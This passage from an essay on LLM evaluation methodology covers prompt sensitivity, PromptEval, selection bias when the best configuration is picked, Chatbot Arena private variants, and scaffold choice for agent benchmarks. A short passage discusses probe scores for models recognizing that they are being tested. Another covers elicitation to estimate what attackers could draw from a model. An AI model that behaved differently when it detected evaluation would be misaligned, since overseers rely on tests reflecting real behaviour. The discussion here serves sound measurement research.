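A few months later, *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested changes in wording rather than punctuation, covering 6.5 million instances, 20 models and 39 tasks. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the paraphrases, and a person checked them. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

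Mizrahi and colleagues argued that different users need different summaries. Write $S_i$ for a model's score with template $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $I$ for the number of templates. Their four metrics are

$$\text{MaxP}=\max_i S_i,\qquad \text{AvgP}=\frac1I\sum_i S_i,$$

$$\text{Sat}=1-(\text{MaxP}-\text{AvgP}),\qquad \text{CPS}=\text{Sat}\times\text{MaxP}.$$

Saturation (Sat) is high when a model's average score across prompts is close to its best score, and the combined performance score (CPS) is high when a model performs both well and consistently.

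| Metric | Intended use | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Building one application around a fixed template | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Average | Presenting a new model's results on many tasks | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Saturation | Input to the combined score | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Combined | Choosing a model for a platform with many uses | 0.720 | 0.713 |

The maximum and the average can differ widely. On a rhyming task, Vicuna-13b tied for the highest maximum, 0.74, but its average was 0.15.

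The combined score is harder to interpret than the maximum and average it is based on, and it can fall when a model improves. A model with an average of 0.50 and a maximum of 0.75 has a combined score of 0.563. If its maximum rises to 0.90 and its average stays the same, the combined score drops to 0.540. Reporting the maximum and average separately avoids this problem.

### Estimating the whole distribution

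Running 100 templates on every item takes 100 times as many model calls as running one. An evaluator who needs only the average can estimate it with far fewer calls by drawing a random template for each item. Mizrahi and colleagues did this for four OpenAI models and repeated the procedure 20 times. Measuring how scores vary between templates takes more calls because it requires an estimate for each template.

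*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, a method that estimates the distribution of a model's scores across prompt templates. A template's score is the fraction of items the model answers correctly with that template. PromptEval estimates the distribution using results from only a small fraction of the template-item pairs.

The method begins by choosing template-item pairs evenly. It repeatedly takes a template with the fewest answers so far and pairs it with a new item that also has the fewest. With 100 templates and a budget of 200 answers, each template gets two. Averaging each template's two answers would not give useful scores, because every template would score 0%, 50% or 100%, and most of the spread would be luck.

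PromptEval then fits a statistical model to all the answers together. The probability that template $i$ produces a correct answer on item $j$ is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\exp[-(\theta_i-\beta_j)]},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the quality of the template and $\beta_j$ the difficulty of the item. This is the Rasch model from educational testing, with templates in the place of pupils. Answers from other templates show how hard an item is, so a template that happened to get two hard items doesn't look worse than it is. Two answers still reveal little about $\theta_i$, so the more accurate versions of PromptEval also use features of the template's text, such as its line breaks and colons, or a numerical representation of its meaning.

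Next, PromptEval fills in the missing cells with the fitted probabilities $\hat p_{ij}$ and averages each row over all $J$ items:

$$\hat S_i=\frac1J\Big(\sum_{j\ \text{observed}}Y_{ij}+\sum_{j\ \text{missing}}\hat p_{ij}\Big).$$

Finally, it sorts the estimated scores. The median is the middle score, and the 5% quantile is the score that 5% of templates fall at or below.

Maia Polo and colleagues checked PromptEval against complete grids, including one they built by running 15 open models with 100 templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. In general, 200 answers were enough to estimate the median accurately, while quantiles near the extremes needed more. On MMLU, PromptEval estimated the quantiles accurately from about as many answers as two full template runs would produce.

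The formula for $p_{ij}$ assumes that a better template helps on every item, which is doubtful. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that the interaction between template and example accounts for 54% of the variability in results on individual examples. PromptEval will therefore often be wrong about single cells. Its row averages can still be accurate if the errors cancel, and the tests on complete grids suggest that they mostly do.

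In the MMLU grid, the apparent size of prompt effects also depends on whether an evaluator pools results across subjects. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the differences between templates were fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, most models' best and worst templates were about 10 points apart.

### How much prompts still matter

Rigid scoring may have caused some of the early findings. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact text match on many tasks, and Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which answer option the model considered most probable. Hua, Tang and colleagues tested this explanation in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) with 7 models, 6 benchmarks and 12 templates. Where they could, they scored the models both with conventional rules and with a second language model that judged whether the response matched the correct answer.

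The judge removed most of the variation. On the science test ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when they all rank the models identically, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. The conventional rules for MATH already recognized equivalent expressions, and they were about as stable as the judge. The problem was therefore badly designed rules, which a better parser can partly fix.

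Rankings on harder questions remained less stable. With the judge, the four open models had a rank correlation of only 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. It rose to 0.90 when Hua and colleagues added three proprietary models, but stronger models that lead under every template can raise this figure even if the order of the others keeps changing. A steady average can also hide many changes in individual answers. When human graders checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, all 12 templates got the same verdict on 73% of questions overall, but on only 52% in GPQA Diamond.

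An LLM judge also has a prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording this prompt reversed model rankings several times on SQuAD v2, a question-answering test, but never on MTBench, a dialogue benchmark.

Results on other tests with clear answers support Hua and colleagues. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, using three very different prompts: a bare question, detailed instructions with an expert persona, and an order to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. However, scores this close to 100% have little room to vary. Two small models with scores around 60% showed no significant effect either, but their results were too noisy to rule out a difference of two points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines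 Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports MMLU accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3% across four templates.

Other work from 2026 still finds large effects, and answer matching can't explain all of them. Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers for search or grouping, so they produce no written answer to misread. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) ran six of these models on 11 datasets with about 40 prompts each. When bge-large used its best prompts and its rivals kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third, so a single developer's choice of prompts was enough to change the ranking. Every model could reach first place if it used its best prompts and the others used their worst, though no real leaderboard works that way. The models were also small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters.

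*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions themselves. The most harmful paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.4 points across six benchmarks, while the most harmful change to individual words, such as a typo or a missing space, lowered it by 6.5. The corresponding drops for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were 5.7 and 9.3 points. A single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes cases where only two nearly equal models swapped places, and some swaps may be due to chance because each condition was run only once.

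The most extreme case is the score for recognizing tests in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. The score has no answer key. Researchers compute it by comparing a model's internal activations on prompts that announce an evaluation with its activations on prompts that resemble normal requests, and the method doesn't specify the wording of either. They tested 36 pairs of wordings on four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation between the score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and 21 of the values were positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies had reported opposite signs, and both results fall within this range.

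About nine pairs of wordings would make a comparison between models reliable if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. With the smaller differences that the study itself measured, no number of wordings would be enough. (These estimates come from only four models in one family.)

Wording also greatly affects tests of how easily a confident assertion sways a model. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured the assertion's effect at 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 points with three families of prompts. The effect had the same direction in all three, but the average of 30.4 points describes only those families.

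Prompts seem to matter least when a strong model gets a clearly worded question with one correct answer and the grader accepts that answer in any form. They matter more for weaker models, and most when the wording helps create what is being measured, as it does for embeddings, test awareness and susceptibility to pressure. Different wordings can change scores a lot without changing how models rank, so *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how unusual models' imagined creatures are, reports both how far scores move between wordings and how well the rankings agree.

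### Which prompts belong in the set

Researchers who average over prompts have to define the population of prompts themselves, because nobody can list every prompt that someone might write for a task. Critics can object that no natural population exists, but educational testers faced the same problem with exam questions and raters. They addressed it with generalizability theory, a method for estimating how far a score carries over to other conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes these conditions as ones "the researcher considers equally acceptable".

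Messing proposes a rule that all prompt variants in the set must keep the task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method the same. The five variants for reasoning tasks in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) would break this rule because only one of them adds an instruction to think step by step. An average over all five combines the effect of wording with the effect of reasoning.

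Declaring a population of prompts makes the average well defined, but the choice of population can still be arbitrary. Two careful evaluators may choose different populations and find different winners. A company can base the choice on its own users' prompts. A public benchmark has many kinds of users and no comparable basis for choosing, so its maintainers would do better to publish the score for each template and let readers apply their own weights.

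Near-copies, like the two rewordings that put A ahead of B, are harmless when the weights reflect real use, because a wording that many people choose should count many times. They are a problem when a language model writes the prompts, because the wordings it produces most often then get the most weight. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen removed prompts that were almost identical character by character, but similar text doesn't guarantee similar results. In one of Mizrahi and colleagues' examples, replacing a comma with a colon raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 8% to 85%. It is safer to group the templates by the choice that distinguishes them and weight each group equally.

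Related prompts also make an average look more certain than it is. The study of test awareness formed its 36 pairs by combining six wordings of one kind with six of another. Treating them as 36 independent draws raised the estimated reliability from 0.26 to 0.63.

Another fair objection to averaging is that it includes prompts no competent user would write. In Mizrahi and colleagues' tests of OpenAI models, a benchmark's original instructions beat the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases, so an average over automatic paraphrases may understate the performance a careful writer would get. But removing the faulty paraphrases, about 10% for one benchmark and 16% for another, left the ranking of the models almost unchanged. Evaluators can also exclude implausible prompts in advance, as Sclar and colleagues did when they barred unnatural combinations of line breaks and separators.

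Clumsy prompts belong in the set if the eventual users will write them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes test sets that include real people's questions with minimal editing, on the grounds that polished expert questions miss important failures. If only trained staff will use the product, the evaluator can reasonably leave clumsy prompts out, as long as they decide this before seeing the scores.

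### Quantiles and the worst case

An average of 70% could mean that every template scores 70%, or that half score 95% and half score 45%. Quantiles distinguish these cases. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what someone unfamiliar with prompting might get. These labels are useful, but nobody has shown that novices' prompts actually fall near the 5% quantile of a machine-generated set.

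The worst score ignores the weights. Suppose 96% of users write prompts like configuration 1 and 4% like configuration 2. At the 5% quantile, A scores 80 and B scores 72, so A leads by 8 points. On the worst score, A trails by 10 points because of a template that only 4% of users write. The worst score may be the right comparison if a single failure is very harmful or if an attacker can choose the wording. For most other purposes, it gives one rare template too much influence.

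Adding templates can lower the worst score but never raise it, so worst cases from sets of different sizes aren't comparable. Sadrieh cites an earlier result in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt, 45.48 points below its best.

A low quantile across templates describes the results for someone who uses the same poor template for every question. Sadrieh found that a single template is rarely the best or the worst on all examples, so someone who words each question differently faces a different risk. Their success rate over many questions will be close to the average, but any one answer may still depend on the wording.

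## Taking each model at its best

For a company that tests many configurations and deploys only the best one, the estimand is the best-configuration score,

$$\theta_{\max}(m)=\max_{c\in C}S(m,c),$$

where $C$ is the set of configurations the company could deploy. (The maximum metric of Mizrahi and colleagues is the case in which only the prompt template varies.) Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimization before Evaluation* that benchmarks usually run every model with one fixed prompt, while companies commonly tune the prompt to each model. A ranking under the fixed prompt can then lead a company to the wrong model.

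Safety testers also need this estimand, because a model that fails a test of hacking skill with a plain prompt might succeed for an attacker who writes better instructions or gives it a command line. Evaluators call the search for such prompts, tools and settings elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that without this search, testers may badly underestimate what a skilled malicious user could do. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five to twenty times would have.

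For a test of this kind, $C$ contains whatever the attacker could use, which depends on the attacker's technical skill, expertise and computing power. One model therefore has several best scores, such as one for an amateur with a chat window and another for a well-funded group that runs many copies together.

### What a search can establish

Nobody can try every configuration. If a search covers $c_1,\dots,c_K$, then

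$$\max_{k\le K}S(m,c_k)\le\max_{c\in C}S(m,c),$$

so even perfectly measured scores give only a lower bound on the best-configuration score. One successful configuration is enough to show that a model can do a task, but failures in the configurations tried don't prove that it can't.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez et al., 2026) gives an example of this limit. The study applied six prompt optimizers, programs that search automatically for better instructions or worked examples, to eight models solving chess puzzles. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 14.5% of the puzzles with the starting prompt and 16.3% with prompts from its most successful optimizer. A prompt optimized for a different model, Jev 1.13, raised its score to 17.6%. The difference is small, but it suggests that the optimizers run on DeepSeek had missed a better prompt.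 *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

Unequal effort can reverse a comparison. In the invented example, A's best score is 80 and B's is 72. Suppose B's developer tries both configurations, while an outside evaluator runs A in only one, picked at random. B gets 72 and A averages 70, so B appears to lead by 2 points on average even though its best score is 8 points lower than A's.

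Developers can skew a leaderboard without bad intent. The MTEB leaderboard for embedding models lets contributors specify their own prompts, and Kostiuk and Enevoldsen note that just reporting the prompt that worked best during development can distort the ranking.

### Why the winner's score is too high

An incomplete search makes the reported best too low, but measurement noise makes it too high. Suppose all $K$ configurations have the same true score $S$, and the evaluator measures $X_k=S+\sigma Z_k$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and the $Z_k$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest measured score then has the expected value

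$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k X_k\big]=S+\sigma e_K,\qquad e_K=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)\big].$$

The second term is the selection bias. To find $e_K$, write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that one draw lies below $z$. All $K$ draws lie below $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)^K$. Differentiating gives the density of the highest draw, and with $\phi$ for the normal density,

$$e_K=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,K\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,dz.$$

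| Configurations tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 27 | 36 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_K$ | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.12 | 2.51 |

Messing uses the same formula but gives 1.95 for 27 configurations and says the inflation is roughly 40% greater than for ten. The correct value is 2.00, which is 30% greater than for ten.

On GPQA Diamond, a score of 77% has a standard error of 3 points. The best of ten equally good configurations would therefore score 4.6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 would score 6 points too high. Comparing such a score with a rival's single run can make one of two equally good models appear to lead.

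These figures assume independent errors. Configurations tested on the same items have correlated errors, because an easy set of items raises all their scores. The shared part of the error doesn't affect which configuration wins, so if the errors have correlation $\rho$, the bias falls to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_K$. With a correlation of 0.5, the score of the best of ten is 3.3 points too high on average. Using four times as many items also halves $\sigma$, and therefore the bias.

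### Keeping the real gain

Configurations usually do differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. Let their true scores vary around the average with standard deviation $\tau$. If true scores and noise are both normal and independent, a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of any observed lead is real on average. With $\tau=3$ points, $\sigma=4$ points and ten configurations, this gives:

| Quantity | Points above the average configuration |
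|---|---|
| Winner's score on the items used to choose it | 7.7 |
| Winner's true score | 2.8 |
| Highest true score among the ten | 4.6 |

The evaluator can remove the bias by scoring the winner again on held-out items, which played no part in the choice. The luck that helped it win doesn't carry over, so its expected score on these items is its true score, 2.8 points above average. The other 4.9 points of its apparent lead disappear. The held-out score is still below the best configuration's 4.6 points, because noise sometimes makes a worse configuration win.

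So the held-out score measures what a search delivers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make this an estimand of its own in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. In the notation used here, it is

$$\theta_m(B)=\mathbb{E}\big[S(m,\hat c_m(B))\big],$$

where $\hat c_m(B)$ is the configuration that a search with budget $B$ returns for model $m$. The expectation covers the choice of tuning items, the search's own randomness and new test items. For a company that will run one search and deploy the result, this is more useful than the unknown maximum.

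Messing's estimate of inflation also counts real differences between configurations as noise. In a simulation based on ratings from 1 to 5, the best of ten configurations scored 0.26 units above true quality, and 73% of the exploitable variation came from which language model acted as judge. This part of the variation is clearly inflation, because a more lenient judge doesn't make the tested model better. But a user can deploy a better prompt, so its effect is a real gain under the best-configuration estimand. A search for a model's best score should therefore vary only what a user could vary, and keep the grader fixed.

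### Real and chance gains in prompt searches

Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open models on the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using two kinds of optimizer and four token budgets. Across the four combinations of subject and optimizer, the winner's score on the items used to select it averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the researchers' reference value.

Much of that excess may not be selection bias. The reference comes from their own reporting method, SIREN, which averages over the shortlisted prompts instead of picking the best one. It weights each prompt in proportion to $e^s$, where $s$ is the prompt's accuracy between 0 and 1. A prompt that is 10 points more accurate than another gets only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to a plain average of the shortlist.

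Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule that chooses the best prompt on one part of the items, scores it on another, and averages the results over repeated splits. Choosing and scoring the prompt on the same items gave a score only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher. This gap is a better estimate of the bias from reusing the items, though it may still be slightly too high, because choosing on fewer items picks slightly worse prompts.

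The more prompts are compared, the more luck can inflate the best one's score. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) compared the best prompt's gain over the starting prompt with the gain expected by chance. They tested prompts, mostly from automatic optimizers, on Google's Gemma 3 12B. They measured accuracy on the group of examples where it was lowest, such as comments that mention a particular religion. To estimate the gain expected by chance, they resampled the test items 4,000 times, subtracted each prompt's observed gain so that no prompt had a real advantage, and recorded the largest remaining gain each time.

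| Task | Prompts | Best gain | Expected by chance | Formula, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| MultiNLI (contradictions) | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Toxic comments in six languages | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than chance alone would give on average. On MultiNLI, chance produced a gain as large as the observed one in only 1.4% of resamples, so at least some of that gain is probably real. The last column is $e_K$ times the standard error implied by the average width of the study's 95% intervals. It matches the resampled figure for CivilComments but is too high for the other tasks, as expected when prompts share errors.

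Using the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group adds a second selection, which makes chance gains about three times as large as they are for accuracy over the whole test. The conclusion about CivilComments holds either way, since the best prompt raised accuracy over the whole test by 0.7 points, compared with the 0.8 expected by chance.

Four prompts significantly improved the group that had started out worst, but only on the model they were tuned on. When Marchenko and Somov ran the prompts on two other models, none of the gains held, and three of the eight results were significant losses. A prompt tuned on one model is therefore a poor way to measure another model's best performance.

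The winning prompt can also change with the test items. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts on five random subsets of a benchmark. With subsets of 200 MMLU questions, the rankings for Qwen2.5-7B had an average correlation of 0.86 between subsets, yet four different prompts came first. For Mistral-7B, a different prompt came first on each subset.

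Du and colleagues attribute this to the top prompts being nearly equal in quality. A company that picks the wrong one therefore loses little, but the winner's score is still inflated. They suggest ranking prompts by their mean score minus its standard error, which favors consistent ones. On subsets not used to choose the prompt, this method beat the plain mean in six of 18 comparisons, lost in four and tied in eight, so there is little evidence that it helps.

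### Rankings after tuning each model

Sadjoli and colleagues ran five models on three public and five internal datasets, before and after tuning the prompt for each model. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other.

When only the instructions were tuned, tau averaged 0.23 over the eight datasets. If there were no ties, nearly four of the ten pairs of models changed order on average. When the instructions and worked examples were tuned together, tau averaged 0.36 over the three public datasets. On GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, a model with only 8 billion parameters replaced a closed commercial model in first place.

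The test items were separate from those used for tuning, so selection bias doesn't explain these changes, but luck could explain some of them. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimization once, so they couldn't measure how much the rankings would change between runs on the same models. Tau was −0.11 on OpenbookQA, a science quiz, but the models already did very well there and tuning hardly helped, so their order may have depended on tiny differences. The models were also anonymous and dated from 2024, and none were reasoning models.

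Lesort and colleagues tested newer models and ran each optimizer three times. Every prompt faced the same 559 held-out puzzles. Three of the models show how much the optimizer mattered:

| Model | Starting prompt | After GEPA | After SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.9% | 32.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 31.5% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 27.0% | 33.9% |

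GEPA revises prompts after analyzing the model's mistakes, while SIMBA compares successful and failed attempts and adds rules or examples. With SIMBA, Flash Lite rose from third place to first. Its lead over Muse Spark is only about 1.3 standard errors, based on the variation between runs, so it may be luck. Flash Lite's gain is well supported, since four of the six optimizers improved its score by 6 to 8 points.

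A larger Gemini model wrote the candidate prompts, which could have favored Flash Lite. But two of the successful optimizers don't use the larger model. They only add solved puzzles as examples, and they raised Flash Lite's score by 6.1 and 6.9 points.

Optimization can also make a model worse. One of the example-only methods lowered Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%. An evaluator who wants the best configuration should keep the starting prompt as a candidate and use tuning items to choose among the candidates.

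### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also search over versions of the model itself. On Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site calculates each model's rating from the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some developers test several variants privately without publishing all the scores. They found 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that process images.

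"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested the effect of repeated entries by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that margin is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points. With 27 equally good variants, the number Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4, the best score would then be about 22 points too high on average.

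Real differences between variants would add to this. In a simulation that included such differences, Singh and colleagues put the benefit at about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage but about 100 points for ten in another, so its size is unclear from the simulation.

Singh and colleagues didn't have the scores of Meta's private variants, so they couldn't establish that Meta released the highest-scoring one, although Messing describes it that way. Several of them also work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

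A developer can sensibly test 27 candidates and release the best. The bias comes from publishing a rating based on the same votes used to choose that candidate, and a new rating from votes cast after the choice would remove it. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every private score and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once to, for example, three. The limit would help less than it seems to, because a developer could test three variants at a time for months, but publishing every score would show how many variants it had tested.

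### Three sets of items and a record of the search

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, published in July 2026, sets out a procedure for elicitation on automatically graded benchmarks. The Network has ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union. Its guidance is to grade all models by the same criteria but to let prompts differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Evaluators split the benchmark into three sets with no items in common:

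| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | A few items, such as 2 to 5 | Trying things by hand and reading the answers |
| Tuning | 70–80% | Comparing prompts, parameters and other settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% | The final score, after tuning has ended |

Evaluators shouldn't look at the evaluation set during tuning. The Network considers tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

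Splitting the benchmark makes scores noisier. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions, so the standard error of a 77% score rises from 3 points to 6. For a search over a few similar prompts, this extra noise could be worse than the bias the split removes. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more, so a large benchmark can set aside a much larger share for evaluation. On a small benchmark, evaluators can average over repeated splits. Different splits may select different configurations, so the average estimates how well the search performs in general.

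The Network also asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded and why they chose the final one. Readers need this record to tell whether a configuration was chosen in advance or was the best of a hundred. If they also have the results for each item, they can calculate the gain to expect from chance, as Marchenko and Somov did. The record also has to include any tuning done after someone has seen the evaluation score, because the evaluation set has then influenced the choice.

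### Equalizing the search

Held-out items remove the bias from selection, but a model that was given a longer search still has an advantage. The simplest remedy is to allow every model the same number of trials. This ignores earlier work, such as the months a developer spent adapting the default prompt to its own model. Lesort and colleagues reduced this problem by starting every model from the same plain instruction to find the best move. The same number of trials also doesn't bring every model equally close to its maximum, because ten trials may be enough for a model that reacts little to wording but far too few for a more sensitive one.

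Equal spending suits a company with a fixed budget, but it gives cheaper models more trials. With the starting prompt, 1,000 calls cost $0.17 for Flash Lite and $1.92 for Luna, so the same money bought 11 times as many calls to Flash Lite. A price cut could change which model looks more capable. Zhang and colleagues set the budget in tokens, which avoids prices but favors models that write little. On the chess puzzles, Luna used about four times as many tokens per call as Flash Lite, counting input and output.

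Even when every model is tuned with the same optimizer, the choice of optimizer can decide the result. Flash Lite ranks first when the models are tuned with SIMBA, but it is more than 4 points behind both rivals when they are tuned with GEPA. Some optimizers also don't work with every model. SIMBA needs to vary the temperature, which Jev 1.13 doesn't allow. An evaluator could run several optimizers and keep each model's best result on the tuning items, but this costs more, and the optimizers may still have been designed around one developer's models.

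Since none of these rules is neutral, measuring each model at several budgets fixed in advance, as Zhang and colleagues do, is more informative. If A leads at every budget, a difference in effort is unlikely to explain its lead. If the leader changes with the budget, the better model depends on how much tuning the user will do. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget, the search has not yet found the model's best.

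A test for dangerous capabilities usually compares one model with a fixed threshold, so the evaluator doesn't need to spend the same effort on every model. But the evaluator's search for the model's best configuration has to be at least as thorough as an attacker's. This is hard to guarantee because the evaluator may have only a few weeks before release, while attackers can keep searching for as long as the model is available.

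## One scaffold for all models, or each model's own

When evaluators look for each model's best configuration on an agent benchmark, they often end up running the models in different scaffolds. GPT may do best in one coding agent and Claude in another. If Claude then scores higher, the reason could be the model, the scaffold, or how well the two work together. Many evaluators avoid this problem by running every model in the same scaffold, but that scaffold may not suit all models equally well.

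### What a shared scaffold makes equal

The argument for a shared scaffold is that an evaluator can credit a difference in scores to the models only if all else is equal, and running both models in the same scaffold makes all else equal.

Requiring all else to be equal is reasonable in practice, because nobody knows how many points one scaffold adds over another without running the same model in both. The requirement is slightly too strict in principle, since an evaluator who knew the size of the other differences could subtract them.

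A shared scaffold only partly makes all else equal. Both models get the same tools, limits and instructions, so the gap between their scores is the effect of swapping one model for the other. But the same software can suit one model much better than another. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give several examples in *Finding the Right Fit*. They ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks, and added GPT in OpenAI's Codex and Claude in Anthropic's Claude Code, for a total of 66 configurations.

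One of the four scaffolds, PI, has no default time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can block the run until the task times out. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on 56–67% of its commands in PI. In one image-editing task, Kimi K3 set none, and its script left the editing program waiting for input until the task's 40-minute limit ran out and the run failed. Kimi made the same mistake in another scaffold, openJiuwen, but that scaffold stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then found the error and passed. A third scaffold, OpenHands, ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, including 48 in which Kimi kept sending an edit command without the required content.

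Using the same scaffold for two models, like sharing any configuration, cancels the scaffold's main effect but not its interaction with the models. The comparison therefore shows how the models differ in that scaffold, and the result may not hold in another.

A minimal scaffold does little for any model, but it still favors models that need little help. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, GPT got its highest score with PI, a scaffold that offers only four tools, and Claude Opus 5 got its lowest.

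A scaffold can also do so much that the model hardly affects the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent has to collect records from an unreliable data service. Every model used the same scaffold, which retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8, so the comparison measured the scaffold. The scoring rules also helped make the scores similar, because they checked the format of the records but not whether they were correct. When the models had to make the decisions about retries, duplicates and submission themselves, and the scorer compared their records with the true ones, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

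### The pair as the unit of comparison

The opposing argument is that nobody uses a model on its own for this kind of work. Without a scaffold, a model can't open a file or run a command, so only a model paired with a scaffold can have a score on an agent benchmark. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, accordingly defines an agent as a model coupled with a scaffold and treats performance as a property of the pair.

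I think the premise is right, but models can still be compared meaningfully. An engine can't move without a car, yet engineers can compare two engines in the same car. Once every model-scaffold pair has a score, the difference between two models in a given scaffold is well defined, and so is their average difference over a list of scaffolds. The argument does rule out scoring a model without a scaffold.

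Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, reply that the two sides are asking different questions. A company that deploys an agent benefits from a better scaffold just as much as from a better model, so it should compare whole agents. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method worked has to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. The results of Li and colleagues show how far apart the answers can be. This table gives Claude Opus 5's score minus GPT-6 Astra's, in points:

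| Comparison | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in OpenHands | +4.2 | −0.7 | +7.9 |
| Both in DeepSeek Harness | −5.5 | −5.5 | −17.5 |
| Both in PI | −7.2 | −8.2 | −30.2 |
| Both in openJiuwen | −1.0 | −5.4 | −12.7 |
| Average of these four | −2.3 | −5.0 | −13.1 |
| Claude Code against Codex | +5.2 | −2.0 | −6.3 |
| Each model's best scaffold | +2.5 | −4.2 | −3.2 |

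On TUA-Bench, which covers general command-line use, Claude scores 5.2 points higher than GPT when the two developers' products are compared, but GPT scores 2.3 points higher when results are averaged over the four shared scaffolds. Both results can be right, because someone choosing between products and a researcher comparing models across scaffolds need different comparisons.

The signs of the differences in the table are less certain than their sizes suggest, because Li and colleagues counted one run per task and didn't measure how much scores vary between runs. Claude's 7.9-point lead in OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4 is only five tasks out of 63, which could easily be luck. The change from +7.9 to −30.2 between OpenHands and PI is about three standard errors, even if we treat the four scores as independent. So the size of the gap between the models probably does depend on the scaffold,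 although which model leads might not.

"Each model's own scaffold" can mean the one its developer built or the one the model performs best with. Claude Code was Claude's best scaffold on two of the three benchmarks, but Codex was not GPT's best on any of them. Developers build scaffolds for many users and purposes, so theirs may not be the best on a particular test.

The right comparison depends on what a person can change, which doesn't quite match the division between buyers and researchers. A company that wants to replace the model inside an agent it already runs needs a shared-scaffold comparison that uses its own scaffold. A researcher who studies how much damage an attacker could do needs each model tested in whatever scaffold the attacker would choose.

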